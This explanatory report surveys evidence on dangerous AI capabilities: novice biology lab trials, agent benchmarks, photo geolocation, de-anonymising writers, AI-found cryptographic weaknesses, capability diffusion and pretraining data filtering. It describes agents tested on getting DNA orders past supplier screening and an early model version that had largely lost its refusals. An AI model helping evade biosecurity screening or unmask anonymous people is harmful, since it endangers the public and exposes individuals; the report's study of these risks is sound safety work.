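The largest public trial in a physical laboratory had a very different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

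Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and everyone received four hours of training in how to use them. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the steps and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

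| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the main outcome, in which four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. The models therefore did not improve results dramatically, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

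The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. The group with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It still suggests that an effect as large as the one in Zhang and colleagues' trial is unlikely for laboratory work with those models.

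Participants' opinions fit the modest result. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Videos can show how to handle a sample, which is hard to explain in text.

### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation. A trial on a computer leaves out the physical steps, and if a person has only a 10% chance of getting those right, perfect advice about everything else can't raise their overall chance of success above 10%.

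However, the models also gave bad advice about steps that involved no manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint study by SecureBio and RAND, analyses the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on one task in which participants had to work out from data which materials to combine before doing anything by hand.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people ended up with a combination and a method that could have worked, and the 12 who succeeded make up 41% of that group.

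If all 60 had received and followed correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The real number would probably have been lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure came from a problem that a better model could solve, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The older models also did much worse on badly written questions, which beginners often write.

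A novice may also spend a week acting on a wrong answer, whereas an expert can often recognize the mistake and ask again. Participants who used AI heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used it lightly. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

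Some researchers doubt that a lack of laboratory experience ever offered much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. Its designers expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials, though they would not be limited to the trial's eight weeks.

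The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025. It is a poor guide to what they could do now, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores far higher than those models on the same kind of troubleshooting questions.

### Agents and laboratory robots

An agent can do the computer work itself, so a beginner does not have to. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models as agents on three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join together, getting a DNA order past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous requests, and writing a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

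The researchers also paid biologists to do the same tasks without AI. They had up to five hours for each task, and all had doctorates or equivalent experience, including at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists averaged 33% on DNA design, 22% on screening and 20% on the robot task. Every agent beat the median biologist on every task it attempted. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on DNA design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task.

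Some of the agents' advantage comes from programming skill. The experts made mistakes in program logic as well as in biology, and a model trained on huge numbers of coding problems makes fewer logic mistakes. Coding skill that developers built for software customers therefore also raises the model's biology score.

In a laboratory check of the robot task, a person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of a robot and the instructions for a standard kit, ran the programs it wrote and passed back any error messages. The model usually fixed each error at the first try, and all three experiments produced the right DNA. This was better than its record in simulation, where it often did not test its own program. So a robot makes physical work more accessible to a model, at least for routine procedures in a laboratory that already has the robot. In chemistry, Chan and colleagues describe a comparable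 system, Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to design, run and improve reactions on automated equipment.

The agents were weakest on the screening task, for which no published method exists. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply established methods very well but are worse at inventing new ones. The result is hard to interpret, however, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the task, which leaves some of the strongest models out of the comparison.

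SecureBio later tested newer models on a harder version. With its safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. In another test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them, and its versions achieved between 78% and 107% of the original tools' performance. Specialised systems still lead at several biological tasks, but a general model can now rebuild some of those systems.

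SecureBio was most concerned about refusals. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all the screening requests, even with the separate classifiers off. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra retained the skill but had largely lost the trained refusals, rejecting only 2.1% of the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

Judgment about experiments seems to develop more slowly than skill at carrying them out. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the private records of real laboratories. An agent receives the records up to some decision and chooses the next experiment, and its choice is scored against a checklist based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the criteria, and the other three agents met 30% or less. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints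 showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but they mostly failed to see which piece of it mattered.

That benchmark comes from a company that wants to work on the problem, and a good scientist might have chosen a different experiment than the laboratory did. But the result fits the rest of the evidence. Judgment about which experiment to run is hard to check automatically, and few papers record the experiments their authors rejected.

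SecureBio's staff contributed to much of this research, including the VCT, ABC-Bench, the computer-based trial and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. The work is careful, but one group's view of which tasks matter has influenced most of what the public knows.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could significantly help a more capable group, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources, create a novel weapon that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

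The thresholds require different evidence. The first concerns bringing existing knowledge to people who lack it, which the uplift trials try to measure. Anthropic's trials with novices, which had only about ten participants, found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that this contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025.

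The second threshold is about discovery, so trials with beginners are of little use for testing it. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, mainly because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling promising ideas from poor ones.

OpenAI's framework draws a similar line. Its "High" level covers meaningful help for novices with known threats, and its "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry but Critical for cybersecurity. The levels measure different things in each field, so they aren't directly comparable, but the ratings are consistent with general training carrying over more fully to software than to laboratory science.

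OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with new threats. They used a version without safeguards and gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is useful evidence about unskilled attackers but weaker evidence about experts, who matter most for novel weapons and would guide the model with detailed questions. Such guidance could help, since the LabBench agents improved when somebody pointed them to the right consideration.

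Neither company puts a number on its thresholds. "Significant" help could mean making success 1.4 times as likely, or ten times. Hong and colleagues mention that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. OpenAI also has a newer test, in which an agent runs weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but according to the passage Turner quotes, the company does not yet know what result would be a cause for concern.

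Trials use volunteers who intend no harm, so developers have to look at their own records for evidence about real users. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 includes five cases involving biology. None of them shows a weapons programme, so they don't prove uplift. A company can see what a user asked, but it usually can't see whether the user had a laboratory, suitable materials or a harmful plan, or whether the answers made any difference. Given these limits, it is unreasonable to demand proof of a weapons programme before a company acts on suspicious requests.

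### How much is still a by-product

Most of the 2025 results involved general-purpose models that companies had not presented as biology products. Much of those models' skill in biology can fairly be called spillover, though developers may already have been choosing biology text or tasks without saying so.

That description fits less well now, because companies have begun openly training models for biology. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) describes as specifically trained on common biology workflows. The model is meant to help researchers work with very large datasets and unfamiliar branches of biology. A second version followed in June, at first for a limited group of trusted organisations. Eligible organisations worldwide could use GPT-Rosalind from September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*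 (2026). OpenAI had a third version by the end of October, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

The June version can be compared unusually directly with GPT-5.5, because OpenAI trained it incrementally from that model. OpenAI found that it was better at beneficial biology, often while writing fewer tokens, but about the same in other fields. In the sum *baseline + spillover + targeted gain*, the difference between the two models' biology scores is targeted gain. The rest is not necessarily spillover, because OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 on biology. Biology has had no counterpart to Claude Opus 5, whose developer said it had avoided training the model in the relevant field.

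OpenAI has disclosed little about the training. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) fits the introduction, the section on data and training, and the start of the evaluations on one page. The card also shows how hard it is to separate the wanted skill from the dangerous one, since it lists a test of help with laboratory work under benefits and a test of questions about laboratory protocols under risks.

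Other companies also sell to scientists. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, lists products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Science, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. A company can make a product for biologists without giving the model extra biology training. Anthropic's offer to academic researchers, for instance, includes connections to databases of papers and chemical compounds. Adding these connections is elicitation rather than targeted training, because they help a model use skills it already has.

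Company descriptions can blur the distinction further. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's general models bind to five targets. "Intrinsic" here means that the models design proteins through their own reasoning and code, not that they learned to do so without training in biology.

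In 2025, laboratory competence was largely a side effect of building a general-purpose model. OpenAI now builds that competence on purpose, for drug developers and academic scientists, and the ability to help make a weapon comes as a by-product. No company has announced that it trains models to help make weapons, and there is no reason to think any wants to.

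## Skills found after release, and how they spread

AI companies test whether new models can help with hacking and weapons because people already worry about both. They can't test for a dangerous skill that nobody has thought of, so users and outside researchers sometimes discover one after the model is released.

Users also far outnumber testers. Suppose a skill shows up once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations before release have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, it will show up about 100 times on the first day.

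A company can test for the right skill and still underestimate it. Scores depend on elicitation, which includes the prompts and tools testers use, and someone may write a better prompt or connect the model to a search engine a year after release. A pre-release score is therefore only a minimum estimate of what people will eventually get the model to do.

### Working out where a photograph was taken

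In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a general reasoning model that could crop and zoom in on images as it worked. Within days, users were posting examples of it working out where ordinary photographs were taken. The surprise was how precisely it could do this. OpenAI had warned in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) that an earlier model could locate photographs, but judged that it generally got no closer than the city.

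The first studies were small. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which researchers gave 50 private selfies to o3, which located them far more accurately than non-experts could. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of harm. A picture of an identifiable person can expose that person's routine wherever it was taken, and a picture of a private home can expose a whole household even if nobody appears in the picture.

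For a larger test, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world. They removed famous landmarks, location data and anything else that gave the place away directly. Then they gave the photographs to two of the cheaper general models, using a prompt they had designed for the task:

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per photograph |
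|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | $0.12 |

These results rarely identify an address, because a circle with a radius of one kilometre can contain thousands of homes. But a stalker who already knows what the victim looks like may need only the neighbourhood. Stronger models and better tools would probably improve the results. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent whose tools raised accuracy on difficult pictures and more than halved the share for which it gave no location.

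Researchers spent years building specialised systems to work out where a photograph was taken, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody needs to build one any more. No developer has announced training a general model for this purpose. The skill looks like a by-product of learning a lot about the world and then learning to reason about pictures, though outsiders can't rule out some deliberate training.

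The skill has defensive uses too. Shi and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash find the details that revealed a photograph's location and guide small edits to them. The same model could place 25.7% of the photographs within a kilometre before the edits and 3.8% after them. The method only helps with photographs that people haven't posted yet.

### Identifying people from anonymous writing

Language models can also infer personal details about a writer from their text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, age, sex and income. The best model, GPT-4, got about 85% of the traits right on its first guess and 95% within three guesses. It was roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people doing the same work.

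Knowing that someone is a 35-year-old woman in Melbourne still leaves tens of thousands of candidates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use personal details to work out a person's name. They selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They then removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave a description of each person to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

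Lermen and colleagues write that "this capability comes for free", because they only had to prompt an existing agent. They also ran a more controlled test, in which a system matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles while keeping 99% of its matches correct. An older method without language models found 0.1% of the true matches, and theirs found 45.1%. Without the step in which a reasoning model compared the best candidates, their system found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from general reasoning.

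These accounts were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying hard to stay anonymous. The system found only 2.8% of the matches at the same precision on a harder task, which was to link the same person's accounts across film discussions on Reddit.

The agent's precision would also be lower than 90% for ordinary accounts. In the test, it named the wrong person for 25 of the 338 users, or about 7%. Suppose someone runs it on 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 contain as many clues as the test accounts, and it names the wrong person at the same rate. It would name about 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly, so some of the harm would fall on people who hadn't written the posts.

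Some evidence comes from people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviews and, checking by hand, judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly.

A skilled investigator could have identified most of these people from the same clues, given a few hours for each. The expense of that work used to protect anyone who wasn't worth it. At $1 to $4 per account, a government could now try to identify 100,000 of its anonymous critics for at most $400,000.

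### From mathematics to codebreaking

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in the codes that keep data private. Mathematical skill should be more likely to carry over to it than to any other part of security.

Encryption can fail because a programmer made a mistake or because the mathematics behind it is weaker than people thought. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found programming mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the model found flaws in the mathematics.

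HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, had passed two rounds of expert review in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, for cryptography that would resist quantum computers. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would help an attacker, but didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one and turned it into a working attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected number of operations in an attack from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The employee who guided the model had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

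The other result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Researchers often study weakened versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Each project cost about $100,000.

The AES result also shows how easily a tester who stops after the first runs can miss a skill. In those runs, the model concluded that there was nothing left to find in such a heavily studied cipher and stopped searching. A researcher then told it that models need a lot of prompting and tend to assume such problems are impossible. It reorganised its search and began to find new ideas. The few later messages were mostly reminders to aim higher.

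Neither attack threatens anything in use, since HAWK is only a candidate and the full AES is unaffected. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) still calls the HAWK result a meaningful break. It reduces the security of the next larger version of HAWK from the intended 128 bits to at most 108. He also suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may be the more important AES result.

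Other models can do similar work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier codes in a new benchmark, along with 6 to 12 full-strength ones. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a separate project in which AI agents, with a human reviewing the results, found eight published designs that fall short of their designers' claims, including a protocol for electronic voting.

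In November, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards that NIST has adopted. ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). However, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards, and no quantum computer capable of serious codebreaking exists.

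The new attack is so impractical partly because the standards get stronger by adding components to the lattice while keeping the size of each component fixed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the attack's advantage grows with that size. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether they can make it a real threat.

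A footnote to the assessment gives perhaps the clearest case of an advance in mathematics affecting security. OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Researchers have since used the result to devise slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, this time for ordinary computers.

The public knows least about the discoveries that affect cryptography in use. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported them. The agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying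 mathematics, so fixing them means moving to different codes. According to CyberScoop (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026), neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or said whether the flaws only weaken them or break them completely.

| Target | In use? | Practical attack? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | No | Only on a toy version |
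| AES with 7 of 10 rounds | No (the full version is) | No |
| Lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Yes | No |
| Undisclosed codes | Yes | Unknown |

Encryption that is secure today may not keep today's data secret in the future. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

Anthropic attributes its July results to the same ability that had solved open problems in pure mathematics. That is plausible, and the symmetry in HAWK is a good example. But Anthropic has not said whether it trained the model on cryptography. Even if the skill was a by-product, Anthropic's researchers were deliberately looking for weaknesses.

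### How a skill spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown set out in 2023 why a skill that only one company has will not stay that way. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, they describe a model's performance *p* with a simple formula:

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *i* is the money a developer invests in computing. The function *f_h* converts that money into computation and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f_a* converts the computation into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods.

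Progress in either function has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect increases the performance that a given budget buys each year. The biggest spenders therefore usually stay ahead and come across new dangerous skills first. Others acquire those skills later, by which time the biggest spenders have found newer ones.

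Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a steeper fall for a standard image-recognition task, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or a factor of about 3.8 a year. If costs kept falling as fast as GPT-3's did, a skill that first appeared in a $500 million model could be reproduced in a $5 million model four years later.

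Most people who want a skill don't have to train a model from scratch, so the delay is often much shorter than four years, and defenders have less time to respond.

Some developers can download a capable model, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones. Others can copy a stronger model's skills through distillation, in which they collect its answers and train their own model on them. NVIDIA's researchers did this openly with programming solutions from DeepSeek's model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse Chinese companies of doing this to leading American models.

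The fastest way to get a model's new skill is to buy access from someone who already has an account. A reseller's customer can use the skill on the day the model comes out, and the developer sees only the reseller's name.

A developer may also put much of a restricted skill on general sale a few months later, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.

The biggest developers can use their lead to protect others only in some fields. In software, a company can use its best model to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that a better model is little help to defenders. De-anonymisation is probably even harder to defend against, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to trace the target's old posts, and a defender's stronger model can't prevent that.

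### The attacks of late 2026

In late 2026, officials in three countries reported more attacks by people using AI.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

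Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

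The British report is the most informative because it identifies what the attackers used. It shows that people can do real damage with cheap general models and resold access, without a leading laboratory's best system or an original exploit. That agrees with AISI's tests on simulated networks. Keeping the most capable model off general sale therefore wouldn't have stopped most of these attacks.

None of the reports establishes how many attacks would have happened without AI. The Japanese figure counts filed reports, which can rise for other reasons. For example, a single break-in at a shared supplier might lead dozens of its customers to file one. Investigators also often have to infer from the speed or style of an attack that the attacker used AI.

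Investigators of a break-in can't show that the model's hacking skill was a by-product, because they can't tell how the model learned it. A tool built around a general model may also carry out much of the attack itself, in which case some of the capability comes from the attackers' own engineering.

### Warning the right people first

When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. In June 2024, policy researchers proposed a similar practice for AI, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities.

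Under one proposal, anyone who discovered a worrying skill in a model, such as its developer, an outside researcher or a government tester, would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would check the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", meaning the agencies and companies best placed to prepare. In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government uses the model to repair critical infrastructure while the public release is on hold. In another, someone makes an open-source biology tool meaningfully better at designing pathogens, and the reports give officials time to work on countermeasures.

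The diffusion argument supports the plan. If large developers encounter a dangerous skill first and others acquire it later, the months in between are the best time for defenders to prepare, but they can do so only if someone tells them about the skill.

However, a skill can't be reported until somebody notices it. The proposal assumes that good tests will exist, and the history of photograph location suggests that this is optimistic. Its definition of a dual-use capability also comes from a 2023 US executive order whose examples are weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and evading human control. An agent that unmasks anonymous writers doesn't fit any of these very well, so whoever discovers it might not think to report it. The proposal's own experts complained that such definitions were too vague. A nervous company could overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports, and another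 could decide that its model fell just outside the rules.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, because a report could delay a profitable product or invite regulation. The 2023 order made some reporting compulsory, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. Foreign developers and anonymous groups that modify open-weight models have made no commitments.

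The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 were close to a real test of coordinated disclosure, with mixed results. The HAWK case went well. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, they helped check it, and the public learned of it in July. The designers had a specific problem to study, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in December in which the NSA urged an immediate speed-up in replacing encryption, eight technology companies backed the call, and officials insisted on the same day that there was no widespread threat. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. CyberScoop reports that because nobody would name the affected codes, rumours spread that common forms of encryption were badly compromised or that banks were days from disaster.

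More detail would have calmed the public but also helped attackers. Even a vague warning helps them a little, because they learn that there is something to find. Mythos Preview made no progress on AES until a researcher persuaded it that the problem was worth attempting, and a rival company's model or staff may need the same persuasion. The head start may be short in any case, since two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other.

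CIRG wants AI companies to reveal which codes resisted as well as which failed, along with what they tried and how much effort they spent on each. This would help with the rumours. A list of codes that had withstood a serious attempt to break them would also help people choose which codes to move their data to, without helping an attacker much.

The hardest problem is that a capability, unlike a software flaw, often has no patch. Replacing the world's encryption is at least possible. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, while the US government has given its most important systems until 2030 or 2031. For photograph location and de-anonymisation, there is hardly anything to replace. A private warning in 2024 would have let people post more carefully, but the pictures and comments they had already published, and others had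 copied, would have been just as easy to trace.

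## Keeping an unwanted skill out of a general model

A dangerous skill is hard to take back once people have a model with that skill. Developers therefore try to keep the model from learning it or keep the wrong people from using it. They can remove related text from the training data, change the model during or after training, and control what users get from it. So far, these methods have worked better on knowledge of dangerous biology than on hacking.

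### Filtering the training text

A developer who filters pretraining data searches the corpus for documents about an unwanted subject, removes them and trains the model on the rest. To measure the effect properly, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered version.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms common in papers on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the corpus. For the last part of training, they used a milder filter, in which a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept those it classed as harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation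 needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biology questions from WMDP. Someone who knows no biology can get 46% of these right by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers also used a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The filtered models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

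However, the filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering therefore does little to stop a model from using information it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without a model. That is reassuring for a single fact, but less so for a long project, where a capable model could find and combine dozens of papers that a novice would struggle to read.

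Researchers also tried teaching models false biology by training them on dangerous papers that another model had rewritten with errors. This did not reliably improve on filtering the training data, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the real biology.

Anthropic got a smaller effect from filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. Scores in ordinary science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the filtered model kept two-thirds of the original margin above chance, and that margin was small to begin with.

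Their work also shows how hard it is to recognise harmful text. One classifier did best on artificial test documents, but when they added it to the real filter, the model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. Real web pages may have differed too much from the test documents.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is a crude method. A long news article may contain one paragraph about a disease, so the filter has to either discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. Models can learn even from short fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

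Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. Their classifier had to use the surrounding words to judge each token, since "virus" can refer to an infectious agent or a malicious program.

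After token filtering, the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on two medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology. Other subjects were unaffected. The filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would have with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. For document filtering, that fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had larger effects on larger models.

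Filtering out a subject might leave a model unable to recognise dangerous requests about it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

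Filtering pretraining data has not yet been shown to work in some of the areas where it matters most. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how the model would have performed if they had been included. The paper also considers it an open question whether the results from language models apply to biological models.

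Outsiders cannot tell how much filtering the leading companies do. Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, as saying that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

Filtering can also be misused. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, explains that the same techniques can remove historical events or political views from a model. A government that filters the text it makes public can even influence models whose developers don't know anything is missing.

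### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

If virology is filtered out of a model's training data, neither would-be attackers nor vaccine laboratories can get that knowledge from the model. Training a second leading model just for laboratories would be extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method meant to produce models with and without sensitive knowledge from one training run. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but training mainly adjusts the virology neurons. The developer can later delete those neurons from the public version and keep them in a version for a trusted laboratory.

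The experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting the group of neurons for a subject worked nearly as well as never training on that subject. Since each of the four groups can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

GRAM also worked better than ordinary filtering when labels were missing, which matters because no filter catches everything. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, the unlabelled virology text trained the whole model under ordinary filtering. With GRAM, much of what the model learned from that text still ended up in the virology neurons, so deleting them removed more of the skill.

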